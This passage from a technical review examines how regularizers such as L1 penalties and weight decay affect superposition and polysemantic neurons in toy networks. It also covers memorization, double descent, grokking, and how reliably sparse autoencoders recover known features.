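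Penalizing the outgoing weights limits how far the model can avoid the L1 penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging those weights. If the loss also includes μv², the smallest total penalty for giving a feature strength q = uv is proportional to μ^(1/3)(λpq)^(2/3). This penalty grows as p^(2/3), while the error saved grows in proportion to p, so rare features are again at a disadvantage. The combined penalty therefore removes features by frequency as well as importance, even though the L1 term alone does not.

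Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face the same problem. Their encoder and dictionary have separate weights, so an SAE can shrink its activations and lengthen its dictionary directions to compensate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) prevents this by fixing the length of every dictionary direction at 1.

### Networks with the same loss and different neurons

Training can also produce monosemantic neurons without an L1 penalty. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) compared the penalty with a different starting value for the biases. The main task had 512 features, each active in 1 of 64 inputs, so about eight were active at once. A fixed random projection compressed the features into 64 input dimensions, and a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons had to recover them through a separate readout.

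Here the features are in superposition in the input, but the hidden layer has two neurons for every feature. The experiment therefore tests whether a network will represent one feature per neuron when it has enough neurons to do so. Jermyn and colleagues activated one feature at a time and divided each neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

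Without a penalty, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that these solutions lie in separate basins, so training can't move from one to another without the loss rising first. Because the solutions have the same loss, the path of training determines which one a network reaches.

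The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak signals caused by interference, and the polysemantic neurons had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all biases near −1. At that value no neuron is active, so there is no gradient. To start training, they added weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly raised the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it wouldn't affect the final optimum.

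Networks started this way had mostly monosemantic neurons at every learning rate, and their loss was comparable to that of networks without the intervention. If the biases decayed too fast, they lost their negative values before the network had learned its features, and more neurons became polysemantic. Rarer features take longer to learn, so they needed slower decay, but decay that was too slow made training very long.

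Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks with L1 penalties of several strengths on the hidden activations. A weak penalty left more neurons polysemantic, and a strong one made the network worse at its task. The best of these networks was about as monosemantic as one that started with negative biases. The paper's text describes the two networks' losses as comparable, but a figure caption reports a lower loss for the one with negative biases. The two methods can also work together, because the penalty changes which solutions are best and the starting bias changes which solution training finds.

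It is hard to tell how much the L1 penalty achieved on its own. According to the text, the networks with the penalty started with an average bias of zero, but the table of training settings lists −1 and bias decay for them. If the table is right, those networks had both the penalty and the negative bias. The readout weights were also separate, and the only weight decay described applied to the biases, so the network could have reduced the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the readout weights to compensate.

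Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons. With the bias method, networks with 32, 64 and 128 input dimensions had 33, 65 and 130 neurons, respectively, with positive biases that responded to many features. Together these neurons computed a nearly linear function that slightly raised each feature's output in proportion to its input. Such a function can use no more independent directions than the input has dimensions, which explains why the number of these neurons was so close to the number of input dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues couldn't explain why it was slightly larger.

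These leftover neurons helped to refine the estimates, so they don't imply that the layer had run out of capacity. An L1 penalty should penalize them heavily, because their positive biases keep them active on many inputs. But the analysis covers only networks trained with the bias method, so it doesn't show whether the penalty removes them.

Monosemantic solutions also depended on layer width and feature frequency. The more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons and lower loss with more than 512. When the average number of active features reached about twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

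### How chance puts two features on one neuron

An L1 penalty can keep neurons polysemantic by preserving chance overlaps between features, even when the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and identify both regularization and noise as causes.

An earlier account of the work, the post *Incidental polysemanticity*, sets out the mechanism for an L1 penalty on activations. The network has tied weights, a ReLU on its output and no biases, with at least as many neurons as features. Each input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1. The hidden activations are then that feature's weights, so penalizing activations is the same as penalizing weights. The loss for feature i is

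(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ki|

The first term pushes each weight away from zero in proportion to its size. The last term pushes every nonzero weight towards zero equally, whatever its size. If we ignore interference, weights larger than λ / (4(1 − ‖W_i‖²)) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. As the feature approaches full length, this threshold rises, and larger and larger weights shrink to zero until only one remains. This takes time proportional to 1/λ. The neuron with the largest weight at the start usually ends up representing the feature.

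With m neurons, two features have their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, and one or both weights fall to zero. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the false signal and both features stay. The L1 penalty is the same as it would be if the features were on separate neurons, so nothing pushes them apart.

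There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found that the formula fitted well, including the factor of 1/4. To bring the expected number below one, the layer would need more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

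Widening a layer is therefore an inefficient way to fix these collisions, although it can remove superposition once there are enough dimensions. In their post, Lecomte and colleagues suggest copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further. Each copy might then come to represent a different feature, but they did not test this.

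### What if the features sometimes occur together?

A reader of the post objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. The reader predicted that far fewer neurons, and perhaps none, would be polysemantic if each feature were active independently with a moderate probability. Lecomte agreed that this was worth measuring but argued that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, so the competition between neurons should usually dominate.

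The reader also asked why the L1 penalty was necessary, since opposite features can share a neuron without increasing the loss when there is no penalty. Lecomte replied that without the penalty the hidden space has no preferred axes, so the number of features per neuron would mean little.

The earlier comparison of antipodal pairs partly supports the objection. If two rare features of importance 1 sometimes coincide, their total loss is lower on separate neurons, as long as λ is below about 0.60. But training may not reach that arrangement. Suppose the penalty has already reduced all but one of a feature's weights to zero. Giving that feature a small weight ε on an unused neuron raises the penalty in proportion to ε but improves the output only in proportion to ε². A small step therefore increases the loss, and the two features stay on the same neuron.

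Coincidences would have to separate the features earlier, while each feature still has weights on several neurons. The effect of coincidences is then proportional to p², because both features must be active, whereas the force that strengthens a single feature is proportional to p. The effect is weak for rare features, as Lecomte argued. It could matter for common features, but measuring how much would require experiments that vary how often features coincide.

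Features that are often active together can also be more likely to share a neuron. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this co-activation produces polysemantic entries in sparse autoencoders, even when the features aren't positively correlated. An L1 penalty can have this effect in the toy model. If two features always have the same value x, sharing a direction reduces the squared weights (see the section on weight decay). If that direction lies along one neuron, sharing also lowers the total activation from 2x to 1.41x. The reader's prediction is therefore plausible for independent features, but it doesn't extend to every pair that occurs together.

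### Why sparse activations are not enough

Bricken and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, tried to train models without superposition by making their activations sparse. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, since features could no longer use combinations of neurons, but individual neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. The team concluded that the approach was fundamentally unworkable for language models, and that worse performance was not the only problem.

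They explain the failure with an example of one neuron that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token with certainty, but when the neuron is off it can do no better than give the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 each. Its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always gives two tokens a probability of 1/2 each, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore has a lower loss, even though there is only one neuron.

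The advantage grows with the number of features. For 1,000 equally common features, a neuron that is on for one of them lowers the loss from 6.91 to 6.90, while a neuron that is on for half of them lowers it to 6.21. A neuron lowers cross-entropy more when it often rules out many features, and a neuron for one rare feature usually rules out only that feature.

Squared error doesn't have this effect. In the same four-feature example, both neurons' predictions have an average squared distance of 1/2 from the correct answer. Bricken and colleagues note that squared error can give polysemantic and monosemantic solutions the same loss, and that some patterns of feature importance favor the monosemantic one. Success in the toy model, which trains on squared error, is therefore weak evidence that an L1 penalty would produce monosemantic neurons in a language model.

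The example restricts the neuron to two values but doesn't penalize it for being on, as an L1 penalty would. A neuron that represents two features is on twice as often as a neuron that represents one. If being on adds a fixed amount to the loss, the monosemantic neuron is best when that amount is between 0.52 and 2.25. Below this range sharing is better, and above it it's better to leave the neuron unused. With 1,000 features the range is 6.5 to 7.9, so the penalty would have to be strong and close to the level at which the neuron goes unused. A network with a separate readout could also avoid the penalty by shrinking the neuron's activation.

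Bricken and colleagues therefore decomposed activations after training instead. They trained their sparse autoencoder on squared error, so it has no cross-entropy loss to reward entries that combine unrelated features.

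## What changes when the training data are limited?

With a fixed training set, a regularizer affects what a network stores as well as how much. Most of the experiments so far used new random inputs at every training step. Liu and colleagues, for example, generated each batch as needed. A network trained this way can't lower its loss by memorizing inputs, because it almost never sees the same one twice. When a network trains on the same examples thousands of times, memorizing them lowers the training loss without helping on new inputs. Weight decay can then influence whether the network memorizes its examples or learns features that generalize.

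### Training examples in superposition

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the usual toy model on fixed sets of T examples. Each example had 10,000 equally important features, each active with probability 0.001, so about ten were active at once. The team rescaled every example to length 1 and used only two hidden neurons so that they could plot the activations. Each of the 50,000 training steps used the whole data set, and the default weight decay in AdamW was 0.01.

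With few training examples, the feature vectors W_i were scattered irregularly, but the activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network had stored the examples in superposition, much as other toy models store features. Individual examples suit superposition well because no two are ever present at once.

To compare the two kinds of storage, Henighan and colleagues extended the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies, D_i, to training examples. If h_j = Wx_j is the activation vector for example j, and ĥ_j is the same vector scaled to length 1, the example's dimensionality is

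D(x_j) = ‖h_j‖² / Σ_k (ĥ_j·h_k)²

where the sum runs over all training examples, including j. For a regular polygon in two dimensions this equals 2/T. In small data sets the examples followed this formula, while the features had dimensionalities near zero. From about 5,000 examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither pattern was clear.

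Test loss peaked in this middle range, so adding data at first made the network worse on new inputs. Researchers call this rise and fall double descent. The peak was only about 1.01, compared with exactly 1 for a network that always outputs zero. Two neurons can represent so few of the 10,000 features that even the best network would have a loss only slightly below 1.

In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes at different dataset sizes. In his networks, the middle range ran from about 100 to 20,000 examples, and test loss reached 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn also found double descent with fewer, less sparse features, with other loss functions and with a ReLU on the hidden layer, so the pattern seems robust, although the exact dataset sizes are not.

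A layer can therefore have many overlapping directions whether it has memorized examples or learned features. Someone who measured only the dimensionality of the true features would wrongly conclude that the memorizing network represented almost nothing.

### What weight decay does to memorization

Memorizing many examples with few neurons requires large weights. As an illustration, suppose no two examples share an active feature. (With ten active features out of 10,000, only about 1% of pairs do.) To reproduce one example exactly, the biases must cancel the signals to its neighbours in the polygon and still leave its own signal at full strength. This requires a polygon of radius R with

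R² ≥ 1 / (1 − cos(2π/T))

and the squared weights then sum to TR². The smallest possible sum is about 7 for 5 examples, 52 for 10, 1,370 for 30 and 50,700 for 100. Doubling the number of examples multiplies it by about eight.

Henighan and colleagues found that vector lengths peaked at around 30 examples. The length of training may have limited further growth, because the learning rates in their schedule add up to about 25 and Adam can't move a weight or bias much further than that. An exact polygon of 30 examples already needs some biases of around −20. A limit set by training length would also fit their finding that longer training raised the peak in test loss.

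They tested weight decay on networks with four neurons, which trained more reliably. Reducing the decay below 0.01 made the peak higher, and increasing it to 1.0 removed the peak. Xie and Li's limit for AdamW may explain this, since it allows weights of up to 100 at a decay of 0.01 but only up to 1 at 1.0. With two neurons, a limit of 1 would allow an exact polygon of only about ten examples.

Weight decay also limits memorization in more realistic networks. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that weight decay and early stopping significantly reduce memorization in diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise.

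Stronger weight decay didn't help the toy networks learn features from less data. Jermyn tested whether networks switch from memorizing examples to learning features when decay penalizes memorizing too heavily. If so, stronger decay should have made them switch at smaller data sets, but they switched at the same size. Instead, networks with very different feature frequencies began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. This pattern was less clear with more neurons.

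A comparison of one memorized example with one feature shows how the switch could be independent of decay. (This is another illustration, with the penalty in the loss and no interference.) A memorized example has frequency 1/T and length 1, so its best strength reaches zero at λ = 2/T. A feature supplies about a tenth of the squared length of each example that contains it, so it disappears at λ = 0.2p. For p = 0.001 the thresholds are:

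| Training examples T | λ that removes a memorized example | λ that removes a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 100,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

With 1,000 examples, any penalty strong enough to remove memorized examples also removes the features, but with 100,000, some penalties remove only the memorized examples. The thresholds for removing memorized examples and features cross at 10,000 examples, when each feature has appeared about ten times. This agrees with Jermyn's result, though perhaps partly by luck, since interference is severe with only two neurons.

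A network can memorize repeated examples even when the data set is large. When Jermyn included one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network stored it alongside four features and left out the fifth feature. When more than five different examples were repeated, the network stored five of them and none of the features. Once the data set was large enough, the number of repeats needed for memorization grew roughly in proportion to its size.

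Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, looked for memorized examples in a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. A few examples scored almost 100 times the typical value on a modified version of the dimensionality measure. These tended to be strange-looking digits, which suggests that the network treated them as special cases. Olah considered the evidence far from conclusive.

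### Grokking

A network can also change from memorizing to generalizing during training, without any change in its data. In this process, called grokking, the network memorizes its training set but does poorly on new inputs, then suddenly generalizes long after its training loss has fallen almost to zero. Researchers usually study it with modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 53.

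Weight decay often drives the change. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes networks whose neurons represent numbers as mixtures of waves with different frequencies. After the network has memorized its data, one frequency grows in each neuron while weight decay prunes the others, and test loss falls sharply. Decay then slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%. Each neuron's response ends up close to a single frequency.

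*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports a related simplification in a network trained on a physical model of magnetism. During the transition, many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero. The paper links this to the combination of weight decay and the size of the initial weights, so weight decay alone may not cause it.

Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the 2,809 possible pairs and a weight decay of 0.0002. Over 25,000 steps, the network saw each training pair about 2,800 times. During training, they tracked the number of effective features, an entropy-based count computed from sparse autoencoder activations. This number dropped sharply just as the network began to generalize. They suggest that the network had used many features in superposition to memorize answers, then replaced them with a compact representation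 of the arithmetic rule.

The drop resembles the switch from examples to features in the toy model, but the experiment used one decay value and one random starting point, so it can't show how much weight decay contributed to the drop. A sparse autoencoder could also assign entries to memorized examples, so the count before the transition may include directions that don't represent general properties of the input.

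Arithmetic may also be a poor test of superposition. In related experiments on reversing and sorting short sequences, Bereska and colleagues compressed the activations of small transformers into fewer and fewer dimensions. The number of effective features never rose clearly above the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed. They attribute this to a lack of sparse features, since such tasks need much the same information on every input. If modular addition is similar, its feature count could fall because the representation becomes simpler, with little change in superposition.

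### Fewer directions in parameter space

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) uses the word "superposition" in a different sense. Xu trained small transformers, with about 300,000 parameters, on several tasks at once. All of them learned to add and multiply modulo 97, and some also learned to add two squares. Xu saved each network's parameters during training and found the main directions in which they had moved. Xu then added the movement along these directions back to the starting parameters and counted how many directions were needed for more than 90% test accuracy on every task.

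The table gives averages over three runs, with generalization times for addition in the two-task networks.

| Weight decay | Steps to generalize | Directions, two tasks | Directions, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,300 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 28,500 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| 0 | Never | – | – |

For weight decay between 0.1 and 0.5, the time networks took to generalize was roughly inversely proportional to the decay. Without weight decay, no network generalized within the training budget. The number of directions generally fell as decay increased, but not at every step. Some of the difference in the number of directions may come from the length of training, because networks with weak decay trained for much longer and their parameters had more time to drift.

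Xu concludes that weight decay packs the solutions to several tasks more tightly. This does not necessarily contradict the toy-model evidence that decay removes features and reduces superposition, because Xu counts directions in which the network's parameters move, while the toy-model studies count features in a layer's activations. A single direction in parameter space can change every weight at once and affect any number of features.

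If the pentagon's five feature vectors all start near zero and grow to full length at the same rate without turning, the parameters move along a straight line. One direction is then enough to rebuild the network, even though the network represents five features. If only two perpendicular features grew this way, one direction would still be enough. Strong decay can therefore reduce both the number of parameter directions and the number of features.

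Xu acknowledges this difference in terminology. The networks moved along few directions in parameter space during training, but the resulting layers were still complex. When Xu decomposed the change in each weight matrix into 128 components and kept only the largest 64, accuracy fell to about 1%, the level of guessing.

### From unlimited data to repeated passes

The toy results with unlimited data apply most directly when the training set contains each feature many times, because memorizing individual examples then reduces the loss much less than learning features does. Training for several passes therefore doesn't by itself invalidate the earlier predictions about which features weight decay removes and how the rest overlap.

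Weight decay, dropout and L1 penalties become less reliable for rare features when the training data are limited. A feature that occurs only once is hard to distinguish from an accident of the example that contains it, and weight decay can't use information that isn't in the training loss. About ten occurrences were enough in Jermyn's experiments, but those used very small networks, and the number may not hold for language models. Repeated passes over the same data don't add new combinations of features that would help to separate them.

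Experiments with unlimited data also can't show whether weight decay will improve performance on new inputs. Decay generally raised the loss in those experiments, but with limited data it can lower test loss by preventing memorization. Strong weight decay can likewise be useful for language models trained repeatedly on limited text (see the section on real networks). The peak in test loss may not appear in those models, however. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that early stopping can prevent double descent and that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't find it.

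If stronger decay reduces the number of features in a real network, training and test loss can help show what the decay removed. If training loss rises while test loss falls, the network has probably lost memorized examples. If both rise, it has probably lost useful features too. A feature count alone can't distinguish these cases, and a network may lose memorized examples and useful features at once.

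## When does less superposition make activations easier to decompose?

Less superposition makes activations easier to decompose when the remaining features stay strong and overlap less. It doesn't help when a regularizer only weakens features, or merges the directions of features that occur together. Even a real improvement can come from representing fewer features, which leaves less to find. (The calculations in this section are illustrations, not published results, except where a source is named.)

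### What recovery depends on

Decomposing activations means finding the feature directions and working out which features are active in a given input, and how strongly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to do both tasks at once. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a score for each task, with the scores taken from a benchmark of artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) matches directions in the SAE's dictionary one to one with true directions and averages the size of their overlaps. The F1 score measures how well a dictionary entry's activity predicts whether a feature is present, and it falls with both misses and false alarms.

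The second task alone is a problem in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse values from few measurements. Elhage and colleagues note that anyone who knew all the feature directions could use it to unfold a layer's activations into feature values. If k of n features are active and the directions are random, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to

k · log(n/k)

In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover k active features out of n is roughly k ln(n/k), multiplied by a constant. For 10 active features out of 10,000, k ln(n/k) is about 69. With only 5 active, it falls to 38. Removing features has a smaller effect if they are rare. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank and a regularizer removes the rarest half of the features, the average number active falls only from 10 to 9.3, and k ln(n/k) falls from 69 to 58.

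Overlap between directions also limits recovery. If no two directions of length 1 overlap by more than μ, a standard result guarantees that one can recover the values of fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active features. With 1,000 features and 39 neurons, μ is at least 0.157, so the guarantee covers at most three active features. With 60 features left, it could cover five, and with perpendicular directions it covers any number. This is a worst-case guarantee, and recovery often succeeds with more active features.

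Antipodal pairs have overlaps of size 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They are still easy to read unless both features are active, in which case only the difference between their values remains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example with three features whose values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a neuron to itself and the other two form an antipodal pair. The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first.

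Cui and colleagues prove that for such arrangements, an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations generally recovers all the feature values only if features are extremely sparse, so that two are almost never active together. They also trained SAEs on toy models with 200 features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, each SAE entry responded to fewer of them.

A regularizer can't make the inputs sparser, but it can make the network stop representing one feature of a pair. In the example, if the network no longer represented the third feature, the SAE's output for the second would rise from 0.2 to its correct value of 1.0.

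### Why weakening a feature can hide it

Suppose a feature of strength q has the value x, and the SAE already has an entry with the right direction, scaled to length 1. The activation along that direction is √q·x. If the SAE's own L1 penalty is α, the best value a for the entry minimizes

(√q·x − a)² + αa

which gives

a = max(0, √q·x − α/2)

At α = 0.4, the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every activation, whatever its size:

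| Strength q | Smallest x that activates the entry | Entry's value at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.04 | Never activates | 0 |

A feature with strength 0.04 does not activate its entry for any x up to 1, although the network still represents it. Learning is harder than it appears from the table, because an entry that never activates gets no training signal for learning its direction.

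Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured this shrinkage in SAEs trained on the toy model's activations. Bal kept the same entries active for each input and adjusted only their values to minimize reconstruction error. In the SAE with an L1 penalty, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input, the values didn't change on average. A TopK SAE can still miss a weak feature if stronger entries fill all the available places.

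Lowering the threshold α makes weak features visible but also lets in more interference. An overlap of 0.157 produces a false signal of up to 0.157, which can pass a threshold of 0.1 but not 0.2. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark with 16,384 features, reports a similar tradeoff. When activation sizes varied more, MCC rose and F1 fell for every type of SAE, because large activations made the directions easier to find while small ones became hard to distinguish from interference.

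Weakening every feature equally does no harm, because rescaling the activations or lowering α in proportion undoes it. Dropout has roughly this effect on antipodal pairs of equally important features. Weight decay applied as a penalty in the loss weakens rare features most. By the one-feature formula with λ = 0.01 and importance 1, a feature with frequency 0.02 has a strength of 0.25, so an SAE with α = 0.4 misses it 40% of the time it is active. The SAE would miss few features entirely, since only those with frequencies between 0.015 and about 0.0156 keep a nonzero strength below 0.04.

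Other regularizers leave fewer weak features. Liu and colleagues found that feature lengths under AdamW clustered near 0 and 1. Under an L1 penalty on activations, a lone feature disappears when its best strength reaches 2/3, well before an SAE would fail to detect it. Hidden features are a greater risk when weight decay makes a network rely on context. In the ideal projection of 10,000 words onto 800 neurons, the average strength is 0.08, so at α = 0.4 the entry for a typical word would be only 0.08 instead of 0.8.

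### Features that occur together

When features often occur together, an SAE can lower its L1 penalty by learning the combination instead of the individual features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and values of 1 and 0.5. If the SAE has one entry for each feature, the activations sum to 1.5. If it also has an entry whose direction is midway between theirs, it can use that entry for the part they share, which lowers the sum to 1.21 and reconstructs the input equally well. But the weaker feature's own entry then has an activation of zero, so anyone monitoring that entry would conclude that the feature is absent.

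*SynthSAEBench* found that when features were more strongly correlated, SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations but had slightly lower F1. It attributes this to SAEs mixing correlated features into a single entry, an effect known from earlier work. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations better while decomposing them less well.

Weight decay can increase this mixing by drawing the directions of correlated features together, and it can also make the mixing harder to detect. Bal counts a feature as recovered if any dictionary entry overlaps with it by at least 0.9. An entry midway between two feature directions passes this test for both once they are less than about 52 degrees apart. In the earlier calculation for two features that coincide 80% of the time, the angle was 55 degrees at λ = 0.03 and zero at λ = 0.04. A single mixed entry would therefore count as recovering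 neither feature at λ = 0.03 and both at λ = 0.04, even though the network no longer distinguishes them at λ = 0.04. MCC avoids this error by matching each entry to only one feature.

How well an SAE recovers features also depends on how many entries it uses for each input. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) represented 50 features in 40 dimensions and trained SAEs with different numbers of active entries. The dictionary directions overlapped least when that number was close to the true number of active features. A regularizer that removes features lowers the true number, so the best setting for one network may be wrong for another. Even one network may not have a single best setting. Shi and colleagues describe work by Chanin (2026) in which the setting that best recovered directions differed from the one that best recovered activity.

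### Tests with known features

Bal's toy model had 32 features of decreasing importance and 8 hidden neurons, and each feature was active in 5% of inputs. After training, it represented 22 features well and had dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 entries on its activations and counted how many of the 22 they recovered:

| SAE | Average active entries | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
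|---|---|---|---|
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, 13 entries | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, 4 entries | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The SAEs that rebuilt the activations best recovered the fewest features. On average only about one of the 22 features is active at a time, so an SAE with 13 active entries can rebuild the activations from many combinations of directions that aren't features. But the exact percentages deserve little weight, because 18 of the 22 features passed the test when Bal retrained the TopK SAE with 13 active entries on a different computing setup.

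The result for four entries replicated better. In both runs all 22 features passed, but two of them never activated the entries that matched them. In the second run, Bal traced each case to an antipodal pair, two features that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions and shared one dictionary direction. SAE entries can't activate negatively, so the shared entry activated for one feature and never for the other. Dropout and L1 penalties on activations both leave antipodal pairs in place, so a network trained with them could still have this problem after more crowded arrangements are gone.

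*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) ran a harder test, using 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of entries and the correct average number of active entries. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types of SAE, which control the number of active entries less strictly, recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance.

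When frequencies varied widely, as they do in real networks, the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%. All of them found mostly the most frequent features. Here k·log(n/k) is about 101, so even someone who knew the directions might not recover every value from 100 dimensions. The TopK SAE succeeded when frequencies were equal, so the directions can be found in such a crowded space, but they were much harder to find when some features were rare.

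Reconstruction quality is a poor measure of whether reducing superposition has made activations easier to decompose. *SynthSAEBench* varied the amount of superposition and found that one type of SAE, which selects its entries one after another, explained more variance when superposition was high, apparently by fitting the interference between features. Reducing superposition could therefore worsen such an SAE's reconstruction even if its entries matched the true features better.

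### Clearer features or fewer features?

Regularizers tend to remove rare features, which are the ones SAEs miss, so they can raise a recovery score without making any feature clearer. Suppose a regularizer removed the rarest half of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test with unequal frequencies. Those features account for only about 0.7% of all activations, so the SAE's task would hardly change. If the TopK SAE still found the same features, all from the frequent half, its score would rise from 43% to 86%.

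The score can rise this way because it counts only features that the network still represents. Dividing by the original number of features as well shows the difference, as in this invented example with 1,000 features:

| Network | Represented | Recovered | Share of represented | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| Rare features gone, the rest no clearer | 500 | 400 | 80% | 40% |
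| Rare features gone, the rest clearer | 500 | 480 | 96% | 48% |

The regularizer helps the SAE find more features only in the last row. Bereska and colleagues' count of effective features could fall in both of the last two rows, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

Both effects occur in the networks that Liu and colleagues trained with positive weight decay. The remaining features are nearly perpendicular, so they should be much easier to separate, but much of the apparent ease comes from the network representing fewer features.

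The main reason to use an L1 penalty on activations is to align features with individual neurons, which gives an SAE almost no advantage. Rotating the activations and the SAE's weights together leaves its latent activations, reconstruction error and sparsity penalty unchanged, so any remaining effect would have to come from the optimizer. Alignment helps a person who reads neurons directly, and if every neuron represents one feature, an SAE is unnecessary.

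A direct test would be to train toy models at several strengths of each regularizer, fit an SAE to each model using the best settings for that model, and report both shares. Bal varied the SAE but not the toy model's regularization, and Korznikov and colleagues generated activations without training a network. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) varies a penalty on the SAE's weights, which leaves superposition in the original network unchanged.

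Such a test would also need to train the models for long enough. Bal studied a model with 20 features and 20 neurons, which has room for every feature, with each feature active in 1% of inputs. About 82% of the features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 steps, but none did after 8,000. A regularizer that slows learning could therefore appear to increase superposition if training stopped too early.

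Reducing superposition during training can reduce interference between features, which decomposing the activations afterwards can't do. In an informal, preliminary note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider how to trace one feature's influence on another. In the toy model, the weights between features are the entries of WᵀW, and interference appears as unwanted weights between different features. These unwanted weights remain even if an SAE finds every feature direction exactly.

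One of their examples has 100 features in 20 dimensions. If all the features have full strength, the squares of these unwanted weights sum to at least 400, an average of 4 per feature. If only 40 features remain, the minimum falls to 40, an average of 1 per feature. A regularizer that removes features can therefore make the network's computations easier to trace, as well as its activations easier to decompose.

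### Is a small reduction nearly free?

Elhage and colleagues' argument that a small reduction in superposition should barely affect performance rests on the slope of the loss. Without a regularizer, training should settle on the amount of superposition s* that gives the lowest loss, where the slope of the loss is zero. For a slightly smaller amount s, the loss is then approximately

L(s*) + c(s* − s)²

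where c is a constant. A 1% reduction costs only a hundredth as much as a 10% reduction. If decomposition becomes easier in proportion to the reduction, some small reduction is worth making.

The formula doesn't cover jumps such as the pentagon's loss of a feature, but it is more plausible for a large network, because the least useful features there may contribute almost nothing. Suppose that, from the least useful feature to the most useful, the benefit of each after subtracting the interference it causes rises evenly from zero. Removing the least useful 1% of features then loses 0.01% of the total benefit, removing 10% loses 1%, and removing half loses 25%.

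These estimates are a best case because they assume that the regularizer removes the least useful features first. Under AdamW, weight decay seems to select mainly by frequency, so it could remove a rare but important feature before a common one that matters little. Losing a feature that is active in one input in a million also barely changes the average loss, even though the network can no longer use that feature on any input where it is needed.

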